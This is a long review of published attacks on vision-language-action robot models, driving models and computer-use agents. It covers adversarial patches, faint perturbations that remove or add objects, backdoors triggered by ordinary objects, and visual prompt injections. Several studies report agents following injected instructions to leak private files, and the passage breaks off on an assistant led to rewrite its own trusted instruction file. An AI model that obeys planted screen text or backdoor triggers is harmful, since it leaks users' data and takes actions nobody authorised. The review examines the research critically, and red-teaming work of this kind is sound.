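A harmless patch of the same size is also an important control, since any unfamiliar object can confuse a robot. A patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's success from 74.7% to 53.3% in Xu and colleagues' tests, but only from 76.5% to 71.7% in the figures Lu and colleagues report. The effect evidently depends on details such as the patch's position, so each study needs its own control.

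### One patch for a family of models

Lu and colleagues wanted a patch that they could make on one model and use on others. They had white-box access to OpenVLA and no access to the models they attacked. Their optimiser looks for the patch δ that maximises a sum of four terms, averaged over many images and placements:

$$\delta^{*}=\underset{\delta}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{1}+\lambda_{\text{con}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}+\lambda_{\text{PAD}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAD}}+\lambda_{\text{PSM}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSM}}\Big]$$

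𝓛₁ measures how far the patch moves the image vectors, and 𝓛꜀ₒₙ measures how much it changes their direction. 𝓛_PAD is high when attention from the instruction's words falls on the patch instead of the objects. 𝓛_PSM is high when the patch's vectors resemble common action and direction words but not the current instruction. The weights λ set how much each term counts. During the optimisation, a second process makes faint changes to each image to counteract the patch, so that only a pattern that works despite these changes remains.

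The team explains transfer between models with an inequality. Suppose another model's image vectors are roughly a linear transformation *A* of OpenVLA's, and the patch changes the error in this approximation by at most ε. Then:

$$\lVert\Delta\mathbf{g}\rVert_2\ \geq\ \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert\Delta\mathbf{z}\rVert_2-\varepsilon$$

Here Δ**z** is the change that the patch causes in OpenVLA's vectors, Δ**g** is the change in the other model's, and σₘᵢₙ is the smallest factor by which *A* scales a vector. Lu and colleagues found that a linear transformation explained about 65% of the variation in a target model's vectors, and that the two models' vectors matched almost perfectly along their strongest shared directions. But the inequality depends on the weakest direction, so these measurements make transfer plausible but don't guarantee it.

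The patch covered 5% of the image. These are the shares of simulated LIBERO tasks that each model completed:

| Model | No patch | Patch made from simulated images | Patch made from real-robot recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (white-box) | 76.5% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.3% | 5.8% | 40.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

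OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA retrained with a better method, so the drop to 5.8% shows transfer only between closely related models. Lu and colleagues' transfer results don't include a harmless patch for comparison, but in Xu and colleagues' tests, noise lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by only about 11 points, far too little to explain the drop.

The patches lowered performance by only 6 to 9 points on π0, which has a different architecture and training data. Noise patches lowered π0's performance by about 5 points in Xu and colleagues' tests, so there is little evidence that the optimised pattern mattered on this model.

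Lu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, testing the patch from real recordings against the separate OpenVLA-OFT models. Removing the two terms for image vectors raised the task success rate from 61.5% to 85.8%. Removing the attention term, the word term or the counteracting process raised it by only one or two points, which is within chance variation for 400 runs. The attack therefore seems to work mainly by distorting image features. Patch size had a much larger effect. The success rate was 79.8% with a patch covering 3% of the image and 20.8% with one covering 10%.

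The paper's "physical" results are for patches made from real recordings, but the team ran those tests in the simulator. They also tried three tasks on a real arm, apparently three times each, and the robot failed every time with the patch in view. They don't give a success rate without the patch, so these trials add little evidence that the patch caused the failures.

### Attacking the encoder alone

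Xu and colleagues' attack, EDPA, changes the image vectors as much as possible and disturbs their similarity to the vectors of the instruction's words. The attacker needs the parameters of the victim's encoders but not those of the language model behind them (partial white-box access), and needs no knowledge of the robot. This access is realistic when a developer builds on a public encoder and leaves it unchanged, but OpenVLA's developers retrained theirs.

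In simulation, patches cut OpenVLA's success rate from 74.7% to zero, OpenVLA-OFT's from 97.2% to 35.2%, and π0's from 85.4% to 53.9%. With noise instead, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 85.7% of the time and π0 80.6%. The same paper proposes retraining the encoder as a defence.

OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use images from a second camera on the robot's wrist. Xu and colleagues couldn't work out how one patch would look from both cameras, so they pasted a separate patch into each view. A single sticker on a table would not appear that way, so the results for these two models may not carry over to a printed patch.

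### Imitating the robot's own arm

Xu and colleagues noticed that their patches and older ones had come to look like parts of a robot arm. They suspect that the encoders overfit to the arm because it appears in almost every training image. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue instead that a model must locate its own arm before it can plan a movement, and that a patch resembling an arm gives it a false starting point.

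Their attack has two parts. One suppresses the image features that the encoder attends to most, which usually include the real arm. The other makes the patch's features resemble both pictures of the arm and words such as "robot" and "claw". Fu and colleagues made a patch on OpenVLA from real-robot recordings and tested it on 12 models in LIBERO, four from each of three families. They had no access to the other families' internals. The average share of tasks completed was:

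| Family | No patch | Noise patch | Plain picture of an arm | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 74.5% | 68.2% | 50.0% | 0.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.0% | 93.2% | 89.7% | 26.5% |
| CronusVLA | 91.8% | 90.5% | 90.0% | 82.2% |

The paper reports an average failure rate of 63.7% across all 12 models, but the rate varied widely between families. The patch disabled the models related to OpenVLA, worked on most UniVLA models and had little effect on CronusVLA. CronusVLA uses several frames at once, which may help it ignore a fake arm that never moves, though nobody has tested this.

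The plain picture of an arm, used as a control, disrupted OpenVLA much more than noise did, which supports the idea that OpenVLA is sensitive to arms. It hardly affected the other two model families, so the weakness may not be as universal as Fu and colleagues suggest.

The study's component test also leaves doubt about how much imitating the robot arm matters. Without the suppression part, the attack was barely better than older ones. The suppression part changes features across the whole image, most strongly where the encoder attends most, so it resembles EDPA's general distortion. Testing an otherwise identical patch that imitated another object, such as a kettle, would show how much the arm matters. The study includes no trials on a physical robot.

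### A patch under the object

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) position the patch more carefully in *One Patch, Many Policies*. Their patch is a 25 cm square that lies on the table beneath an object the robot has to handle. The simulator draws it with the correct perspective for both cameras and hides the parts that other objects cover, which avoids the problem with EDPA's separate patches.

The optimiser works on the last layer before action. It compares the vectors there with and without the patch and makes them as different as possible, without specifying any particular wrong movement. The team had white-box access to FastWAM, a world action model, which learns to predict how a scene will change as well as how to act. They then used the patch on four other models without any access to them. One of the two versions they made gave these results in simulation:

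| Model | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (white-box) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

This is the best evidence so far that one patch can disrupt very different models. π0 did even worse than the model the patch was made on. The same study remade Lu and colleagues' attack on FastWAM and put it under the objects, which cut π0's success to 49.0%. π0's apparent resistance in the earlier tests may therefore have come more from how Lu and colleagues made and placed their patch than from π0 itself.

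Position mattered about as much as the pattern. When the team moved the optimised patch to three fixed places on the table, FastWAM completed 73% to 86% of tasks. A random pattern under the object lowered completion more than the optimised patch did in those places. The random pattern accounted for more than half of FastWAM's total drop, so part of the attack's effect comes from placing a conspicuous pattern under the object, whether or not it is optimised.

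The patch was less effective on tasks unlike those used to make it. The five models completed at most 19% of the Long tasks, which the team had used to optimise the patch, but 44% to 80% of the Spatial tasks. The paper reports that printed versions also disrupted a real robot, but its main text gives no success rates for those trials.

### Watching only the start of a task

Attacks such as UADA assume that the attacker has recordings of complete tasks. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) give the attacker only the first 10 to 40 frames of tasks that can last 220 to 520 steps. The attacker still has partial white-box access, which means they can use the model's internal signals but can't change the model. The method places the patch on the part of the image that receives the most attention from the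 instruction's words. It then optimises the patch's pattern to shift that attention away from the objects named in the instruction and alter the arm's path.

OpenVLA failed an average of 81% of simulated tasks with 30 frames and 59% with 10 frames. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper gives no LIBERO results without a patch or with a harmless one. Under one of the older attacks in the comparison, OpenVLA failed only 12% of the Long tasks, but other teams found that it fails almost half of them with no patch. Perhaps Wang and colleagues counted only the tasks that the robot could complete without an attack.

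Their tests on a physical arm gave much clearer results. They printed a patch 18 cm square and mounted it facing the overhead camera. OpenVLA attempted each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. The patch cut the success rate from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle in a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between bowls.

Differences this large can't be due to chance. But the trials didn't include a harmless patch for comparison, and a blank card of the same size might have caused some of the failures. It probably wouldn't have caused most of them, since the noise patches in the simulated tests lowered OpenVLA's performance by 5 to 21 points, compared with 50 or 60 in these trials.

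A real attacker would also have to compute, print and place the patch before the robot finished its job, and computing it took about 50 seconds on a high-end chip. The attack is more practical against a robot that repeats the same job, because the attacker can film the start of one run and disrupt the next.

### A patch that looks ordinary

Most of these patches look like coloured noise or scrambled machinery, so a person might notice and remove them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents DURA, a method that alters an ordinary picture using a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, DURA nudges the picture towards one that makes the robot perform a chosen action, such as staying still. It also pulls the picture towards the original to keep it looking natural.

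DURA has a white-box version and a black-box version that uses only the actions the model predicts. In simulation, OpenVLA completed 76.5% of tasks without a patch, 60.5% with the unaltered picture, 14.0% with the black-box patch and none with the white-box patch. A related model, π0-FAST, completed 85.5% without a patch, 79.2% with the unaltered picture and none with either DURA patch. Under Lu and colleagues' attack, π0-FAST still completed 74.0%, only about 5 points less than with the unaltered picture.

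The black-box version sends the model about 200,000 queries per patch at the default setting, so the attacker would need a copy of the model or an online service that allows that many queries. The claim that the patches look natural is based on six automatic measures of image quality, not on people's judgements.

### Making the arm do something in particular

DURA aims for a chosen action, but its reported success rates count failed tasks. An arm that freezes, one that moves forward and one that waves about at random all score 100%. Han and colleagues define a separate measure for steering, the average share of steps in which the robot performs the chosen action:

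$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{T^{(i)}_{\text{target}}}{T^{(i)}}$$

Here *N* is the number of runs, *T*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the number of steps in run *i*, and the numerator is the number of steps that match the attacker's choice. The paper's main text calls this score high but doesn't give its value.

A demonstration on a physical arm is more informative. The robot was putting a slice of bread in a basket when the team placed a printed patch in view, and it stopped. It resumed when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. This rules out a coincidental failure, but the demonstration covers only one task. The robot might also have stopped because it didn't recognise what it saw, which the team could have tested by showing it the unaltered picture. The team also reports making the arm move forward when it shouldn't, which is harder to explain as confusion.

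Wang and colleagues also optimised a patch to move the arm in a chosen direction that would bend its path sharply. In the first frame with the patch, most movements differed from the normal direction by 30 to 60 degrees. This shows that the patch had an immediate effect, but it doesn't show how close the arm came to the chosen direction.

*One Patch, Many Policies* shows that an attacker can also control which object a robot mishandles. In six tasks with two movable objects, the team put the patch under the second object. The robots completed seven of 300 simulated runs with the version in the table. In 265 of the 293 failures (90%), the robot had already handled the first object correctly. An attacker could use this to let a robot work normally until it reaches a particular item, but couldn't choose what it would then do with that item. The team didn't test a random pattern under the second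 object, which would have shown how much of this selectivity comes from position alone.

Some robot models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, which gives an attacker another target. TRAP (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses patches to take over this reasoning. Han and colleagues group it with attacks that need no gradients from the victim model but must transfer to it from a model the attacker can access. Liu and colleagues write in their survey that attackers can optimise the same kind of patch to corrupt perception, reasoning or movement.

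Changing a robot's reasoning could in principle make its arm easier to steer, because one wrong object name in a plan can redirect a series of movements, but only if the arm follows the plan. In the driving tests on Alpamayo, the stated reasoning and the planned path were only weakly linked, so a patch that rewrites a robot's reasoning may leave its movements unchanged.

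## Changing one object in what the model perceives

A vision-language-action model outputs a movement whatever the image looks like, so a patch that distorts most of what the model sees can make a robot arm fail. Other robots and experimental driving systems use a vision-language model that writes a plan in words, and separate software turns the plan into motion. If the image makes no sense, such a model may not produce a plan. Some researchers have therefore tried to change a single object in what the model perceives and leave the rest of the scene intact.

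### Why scrambling a scene can fail

*ADVEDM* (2025) presents an attack of this kind on driving models and robot arms. In one example, a driving model sees a green light, a truck ahead in its lane and cars in the lane to the left, and decides to continue straight at a safe speed and distance. Older attacks push the vectors for the whole image away from their normal values. Under one of these, the model describes a plate of fruit on a table with a cat nearby. That description doesn't fit its instructions to drive, so it makes no driving decision.

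When the new attack removes the truck, the model still identifies the green light correctly but finds nothing ahead in its lane, and decides it can accelerate. When the attack adds a pedestrian, the model decides to brake and wait. Both are normal driving decisions, so the car's control software has no obvious reason to reject them.

Kong and colleagues, who covered a simulated car with an adversarial texture, also found that faint noise across the whole image rarely misled the driving model Dolphins. The noise led to wrong plans in 4% of cases, compared with 78% for the texture. They offer a different explanation, suggesting that much of the noise falls on parts of the image that the model largely ignores.

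A missing plan isn't always harmless, since a moving car might continue with its last command.

### Removing or adding an object

The attacker in *ADVEDM* can change the image file and has access to the model's vision encoder and matching text encoder, but not to its language model. EDPA needs the same partial white-box access. An attacker can get this access to Dolphins because its CLIP encoder is unchanged.

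To remove an object, the method first finds it by comparing each tile's vector with the text vector for the object's name. It marks the most similar tiles. An optimiser then looks for an altered image *I′* that minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

$$\min_{I'}\;\; w_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+w_2\mathcal{L}_{p}+w_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{fix}}\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert I'-I\rVert<\epsilon$$

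𝓛_cls is the similarity between the image's class token and the object's text vector, so reducing it weakens the object in the summary of the whole image. 𝓛ₚ is lowest when the marked tiles' vectors match those from a copy of the image with these tiles blanked out. 𝓛_fix is lowest when the other tiles' vectors, multiplied by the attention they receive, stay the same. The weights *w* balance the terms, and ε limits how much the altered image can differ from the original, *I*.

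To add an object, the researchers generate a picture of it, because text and image vectors don't match closely enough for its name alone to work. They choose a background area by hand, and the optimiser pulls that area's vectors towards those of the picture. The background normally gets little of the model's attention, so the method also increases attention to that area.

The third term was essential for preserving the rest of the scene. Without it, only about 35% to 40% of the objects in the model's original description still appeared after the attack.

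### How often it worked

The team tested five open models on 1,000 everyday photos and asked for descriptions. They then tested three of these models and Dolphins on 100 images from each of two driving datasets. An attack on a driving model succeeded if the decision was the one that would make sense with the object removed or added. The averages were:

| Attack | Object removed or added in the description | Original objects still described | Intended driving decision |
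|---|---|---|---|
| Three older attacks | 73.9–85.2% | 11.3–19.2% | 14.3–19.5% |
| ADVEDM, removing an object | 76.8% | 66.7% | 74.5% and 80.8% |
| ADVEDM, adding an object | 70.2% | 71.6% | 71.5% and 76.3% |

The older attacks usually removed the target from the description, but they also removed most other objects. The preservation figure for removal somewhat understates how selective the new attack is, because the formula counts the target as a lost object. If the original description names five objects, an attack that removes only the target scores 80%.

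The driving comparison favours the new attack because only the intended decision counts as a success. An older attack that caused a different dangerous decision would count as a failure. The results tables give no rate for unaltered images, so they don't show how often a model would have overlooked the object anyway. There is also no preservation rate for driving, because a driving decision doesn't list everything in view.

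For robot arms, the team photographed 100 arrangements of objects on a desk and tested four models, including EmbodiedGPT, which is designed for robots. Removing an object produced the intended plan in 68.8% of cases, and adding one did so in 64.5%. The researchers also connected the models to a physical arm and filmed it acting on the plans, but these rates come from the photos.

In one task, the arm has to take a CD off a toy car and put a toy person on a triangle. When the attack removes the triangle, the model plans to move the CD and then wait for instructions, which is hardly more dangerous than abandoning the task. When the attack adds a cup, the model plans to put the toy person in the cup. The arm would need a position for a cup that doesn't exist, so a depth sensor or a separate detector might catch this error.

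### The gap left by a hidden object

Hiding an object from a model can make it report a nonexistent one in its place. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2026) argues that this happens when an attack suppresses the vectors for one part of the image and the language model fills in what is likely to be there. In one of the paper's examples, an older attack hid a person, and the model reported a nonexistent fire hydrant.

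The paper's own method makes the object's vectors resemble those of the background. In tests on three open models, it hid the object in 89% to 98% of photos. It kept 77% to 86% of the other objects in the description, compared with 42% to 62% for the older method.

The removal attack in *ADVEDM* imitates blanked-out tiles, so it may leave the kind of gap that Guesmi and Shafique describe. They didn't test that attack, and they allowed pixel changes more than six times as large as *ADVEDM* did, so the preservation rates in the two studies aren't comparable.

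Their figures for invented objects are less convincing. In 23 of the 24 results for attacked images, the rates of invented and preserved objects add up to exactly 100%. The definitions don't require this, so the two rates may not be independent measurements.

### Changes of at most 4/255

A digital image normally stores the red, green and blue value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Under a limit of 4/255, an attacker can raise or lower each value by at most four, or 1.6% of the full range. The change is too faint for most people to notice.

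The main tests in *ADVEDM* used a limit of 8/255 on changes to the image. The paper's formula applies this limit to the combined change across the image, which would allow only one colour value to change by eight levels. The team presumably meant to limit the change in each value separately.

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, tested whether models are safe at 4/255 or below. They had white-box access to Qwen3-VL, an open model. Their optimiser matches the image vectors that reach the language model, position by position, to those of a different picture, so it tries to replace the whole scene rather than one object.

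An attack counted as a complete success if the model named the new main object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original one was. Across 469 pairs of images, this happened 8.7% of the time at 2/255, 38.2% at 4/255 and 72% at 16/255. At 4/255, the model confirmed the new object in 80.6% of cases. Few of these answers are likely to come from a general tendency to answer yes, because under another attack that almost never changed the main object, the model confirmed the new one only about 9% of the time.

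On 128 pairs of videos, the rate of complete replacement reached 35.9% when each colour value could change by at most 1/255 of its range. The optimiser altered only the frames that the model would sample, so a system that samples at a different rate might pick up unaltered frames.

Some results mixed the two pictures. In one case, the model described the new picture's tabby cat lying on the original photo's sunlit stone steps. Zhang and colleagues call this semantic fusion. They were trying to replace the whole scene, but an attacker targeting a robot would want a new object in the old setting, because the scene remains plausible.

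### Were closed models affected?

Zhang and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen3-VL and its predecessor Qwen2.5-VL, optimising each altered image on the model under attack. On a third open model, LLaVA-1.5, the optimisation didn't converge in the allotted steps. They didn't test any closed commercial models or check whether the changes survive compression or rescaling, and they say their figures don't represent the resources a practical attack would need.

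Closed models have been vulnerable to larger changes. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *V-Attack*, replaced one object with another at 16/255, using only CLIP encoders to design the changes. A tile's final vector also carries information from elsewhere in the picture, so altering it is an imprecise way to change one object. They instead altered "value" vectors, which the encoder calculates inside its last attention layer and which say more about the tile itself. The results on 300 photos were:

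| Model | Score for descriptions | Score for questions about the object |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.668 | 0.597 |
| GPT-5 | 0.534 | 0.405 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.453 | 0.440 |
| Claude 4 | 0.263 | 0.217 |

A partial change earns half a point, so these scores aren't success rates. GPT-5's score of 0.534 could mean that the attack fully replaced the object in 53% of descriptions and had no effect on the rest, or that it fully replaced the object in 7% and partially changed it in the rest.

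The removal attack in *ADVEDM* also transferred to closed models at 16/255, succeeding 55% to 60% of the time on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. This test used 100 everyday photos, not driving scenes. Neither study tested a closed model at 4/255.

### Why faint changes are hard to make physical

All these attacks alter an image after the camera has taken it. The changes can cover the entire picture, including the sky and the road, so an attacker can't just print them on a sticker. Camera noise, automatic exposure and compression can also shift colour values by several levels. Each change is tuned to a single image, which is also a problem for PhysPatch on a moving car.

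*ADVEDM* acknowledges that its attack works only on digital images. Its experiment with a physical robot arm also altered the arm's visual input digitally. The paper suggests that an attacker could change the images by intercepting network traffic, and it leaves printed patches to future work.

Attackers who control the camera feed could also replace it with an old recording or paste in an obvious fake, so faint changes are useful to them mainly when a person or another program checks the same images. Faint changes make more sense for someone who owns the image file, such as a user who wants to hide a private object from a model before uploading a photo. Guesmi and Shafique have this use in mind, among others.

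Printed labels and posters can also change a single concept, but the evidence comes from a simulated household robot and from production cars that probably used conventional detectors. The closest physical evidence for adding an object to a vision-language model's view is PhysPatch's single example of a false stop sign in a real scene. There appears to be no published success rate for printed versions of the attacks in *ADVEDM*, *V-Attack* or *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*.

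### Backdoors triggered by ordinary objects

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training can plant a backdoor instead of altering the image. The model then works normally until a chosen trigger appears. Many earlier backdoors used a pattern of pixels as the trigger. Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, used ordinary objects and ideas instead. They assume the attacker controls both the training data and the training process, as a dishonest supplier might.

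In one method, a small classifier scores how strongly each training photo shows a concept, such as a dog. If the score is high enough, the attacker inserts a fixed phrase into the photo's caption. After training on these captions, the model LLaVA produced the phrase for 95.8% to 100% of the photos that should trigger it, depending on the dataset. Image-cleaning software disabled the backdoors triggered by pixel patterns but not this one, since a photo of a dog still shows a dog after cleaning.

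The attack made normal captions worse, lowering a standard quality score from 137.8 to 118.0 on the largest dataset. Choosing a trigger is also difficult for the attacker. Developers would probably notice a backdoor triggered by a common object such as a dog, but a rare object might never appear unless someone places it in the scene.

The other method corrupts a concept that is absent from the training photos. The researchers temporarily add a layer whose units represent named concepts, suppress the units most closely linked to the word "cat", and train the model to adapt. They then remove the layer, so the finished model has its normal structure. In their example, the model labels a cat as a dog. Success rates on three datasets were 34.1%, 70.5% and 98.9%, and the largest dataset had the highest rate. These rates measure how often the word "cat" disappeared from captions, not how often "dog"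 replaced it.

Shen and colleagues tested only captions and answers to questions. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, had already trained a model to recommend sudden acceleration when an image contains a red balloon. It did so for 92% of 100 real photos of people holding balloons, and for only about 1% of ordinary street images without one. This comparison doesn't test whether a different balloon or another bright object would trigger the same advice. No car acted on the advice. With a football as the trigger, further training on 3,000 clean images could reduce the attack's success rate to zero.

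Robot arms can have similar backdoors. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes GoBA, which uses everyday objects as triggers and requires no access to the model once it is in use. *TMT* (2026) shows a simulated example in which a robot with this backdoor is supposed to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket, but instead picks up and carries the trigger box. *FlowHijack* (2026) uses triggers such as a potted plant or a person wearing a watch, and includes demonstrations on a physical arm.

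In *AttackVLA* (2025), a backdoor made a physical robot arm carry out a series of actions chosen by the attacker, such as putting fried chicken in a rubbish bin, in an average of 50% of trials. The backdoored models completed only 60% of their normal tasks, so an owner might replace the robot before anyone used the backdoor.

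## Misleading screens shown to computer-use agents

Anyone who can get an advert, a product photo or an email onto a computer-use agent's screen supplies some of the pixels it receives, so the agent lacks the protection that a camera gives a robot against faint image changes. These agents can also do serious harm without acting physically, since many have access to the user's files and accounts.

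### From screenshot to keystroke

A computer-use agent takes a screenshot and passes it to a vision-language model, along with the user's request and a record of earlier steps. The model replies in text, which usually includes reasoning, a plan and the next action in a fixed format. A parser extracts the action from this text, and the computer carries it out as a click, keystrokes or a command. The agent then takes a new screenshot and repeats the process.

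Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, write one turn of this loop as:

$$y_t=M(I_t\oplus_{\Omega}\delta,\;b,\;h_t),\qquad a_t=P(y_t),\qquad E_{t+1}=T(E_t,a_t)$$

Here *Iₜ* is the screenshot at step *t*, *b* is the user's task and *hₜ* is the history. The model *M* outputs the text *yₜ*, the parser *P* turns it into the action *aₜ*, and *T* describes how the action changes *E*, the state of the computer. The attacker's image δ fills a region Ω of the screenshot. The attacker controls only this region, but the text, the action and the new state all depend on it.

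An attacker can control such a region without hacking a website, because online shops let sellers upload product photos, social networks let strangers post pictures, and anybody can send an email. The user may not be watching, since agents are meant to work alone.

### Written instructions on copies of familiar websites

The simplest attack is an instruction that the agent reads on the screen, a visual prompt injection like CHAI's road signs. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 306 cases on working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The instruction appeared in a pop-up on the first three, in a chat message on Messenger and in an email on the email service. The user asked for something harmless, such as help buying cheap glasses. The attacker wanted the agent to leak private information, to do something unauthorised such as changing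 a file, or, in 55% of cases, to do both.

Two of the eight agents could control a whole computer. These were Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, running in Anthropic's own framework. The other six worked only in a web browser. Three language models read the log of each run and voted on whether the agent had attempted the malicious task and whether it had completed it. The majority vote matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completion. The agents completed the malicious task at these rates, averaged over three runs:

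| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7, whole computer | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Sonnet 3.5, whole computer | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5, browser | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, browser | 87.7% | 84.2% | 49.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Sonnet 3.7, browser | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
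| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, browser | 73.7% | 86.0% | 87.7% | 53.3% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, browser | 79.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

The paper's headline attack success rates, 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser agents, are maximums from small groups of cases. The published percentages imply that the 51% is based on 13 Messenger cases and the 100% on 19 Amazon cases, each run three times. Across all 219 cases for computer-use agents, the success rate works out to about 30% for Sonnet 3.7 and 13% for Sonnet 3.5. The results table has no rates without an attack, but an agent asked to buy glasses is very unlikely to send someone a bank file by chance.

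Completion rates can understate the harm. On Booking, Sonnet 3.7 attempted the malicious task in 59% of runs and completed it in 37%. An agent that uploads a private file but fails to delete the original as instructed has not completed the task, but it has still leaked the file.

### Did the defences in VPI-Bench help?

Anthropic trains its models to resist prompt injection and adds a further layer of protection in its computer-use framework. Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rates for the two computer-use agents to these defences. Their data don't isolate the effect, though, because the two groups of agents faced different cases. The computer-use agents' cases involved local files and commands, while the browser agents' cases needed only a web account. Sonnet 3.7 was tested in both groups, and on Messenger it did worse with Anthropic's framework than in the browser.

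The browser agents could also read the page's code, where the instruction appeared as text. DeepSeek-V3, which can't process images, completed 79% of the malicious tasks on Amazon. The browser results therefore partly measure text injection, and they can't show how well an instruction works when the agent has only the image.

Cao and colleagues also added a warning about such attacks to the models' system prompts. The warning lowered the attacks' success rate for some combinations of model and website and raised it for others, with no clear benefit overall. They suggest having a separate model check each action and limiting what an agent may do without permission, but they didn't test either.

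How well the malicious task fitted the user's request mattered much more. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 97% of runs when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in 17% when the user asked only for a summary. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so an instruction to send one more may seem like part of the task. Similarly, Sonnet 3.5 recognised the attack in about two thirds of the computer-use cases on Booking and the BBC, but in fewer than 16% of those in email.

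### A stronger attack on closed models

The models in VPI-Bench date from 2025 or earlier. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that most existing attacks hardly worked on them.

Their main tests used scanned documents instead of live screens. The user asked a question about a document, and the attacker could change only the image. In one version, the attacker tried to make the model reveal a personal detail that its developer had told it to keep secret. In the other, the attacker tried to make it produce a particular tool call, a structured output that makes software perform an action such as paying a bill. This second attack counted as successful only if the function name and every argument were exactly right. That is much stricter than Ling and colleagues' test of printed signs, in which any mention of the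 target word counted.

Images with pixels optimised on open models almost never succeeded in this test. Two such methods always failed on all six models, and a third succeeded at most 10% of the time. Written instructions in the style of VPI-Bench succeeded somewhat more often, but never extracted private details from the three commercial models.

This does not contradict *V-Attack*, which used CLIP encoders alone to change an object in GPT-5's descriptions, because an exact command is a much narrower target than a wrong object. Chen and colleagues point out that a classifier with *K* labels has only *K* possible outputs, while a language model with a vocabulary of *N* words and word fragments has *Nᴸ* possible outputs of length *L*. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible outputs of length 20. The attacker needs one particular output, and small differences between models may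 be enough to prevent it.

Earlier written attacks described a task and tried to make the model prefer it to the user's. Chen and colleagues' attack instead tries to control the form of the model's response, so the model can do what the attacker wants and still answer the user. A language model then improves the text over as many as 1,600 attempts, using feedback on how the target model responded. The results were:

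| Model | Tool call, VPI-Bench style | Tool call, new attack | Private detail, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% | 85% | 82% |

The search made the largest difference on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the two most resistant models. Ready-made versions of the new text produced the tool call in 6% of cases on these models, while an adaptive attack succeeded almost half the time. Both models would have looked nearly secure in a safety test that used a fixed list of attacks.

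An attacker who can't test images on the target model can develop them on another. Images developed on Opus 4.7 worked on GPT-5.5 in 20% of cases and on Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39%. The paper states that 46% of the images that fooled Opus 4.7 also fooled Gemini, but this figure appears to be 39% divided by Gemini's own 85%, which is a different measure. In a separate test, the team kept the model the same but moved the text to a different document with a different question. The text still worked in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini.

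The text was visible, so a person looking at the image might notice it. When the text almost blended into its background, the attack never worked on Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, but still worked on Gemini in 77% of cases.

These rates may not apply directly to computer-use agents, because the image was part of the user's message. An agent often receives its screenshots as the output of a tool, and developers train models to give less weight to instructions from tools than to those from users. Chen and colleagues expect their attack to be weaker in that setting but didn't test it.

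None of the seven simple defences tested brought the attack success rate close to zero on all three commercial models. The most consistent one extracted the text from the image and gave it to the model separately, marked as untrusted. With it, attacks still succeeded 21% of the time on GPT-5.5, 6% on Opus 4.7 and 5% on Gemini. The attacks were developed without these defences, so attacks adapted to them would probably succeed more often.

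### An agent that rewrites its own instructions

Chen and colleagues also tested their attack on a simulation of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can run commands on its owner's computer. The assistant was connected to a Discord group chat, where the attacker was a member with no special rights. The attacker wanted the assistant to rewrite one of the files it loads as trusted instructions each time it starts.

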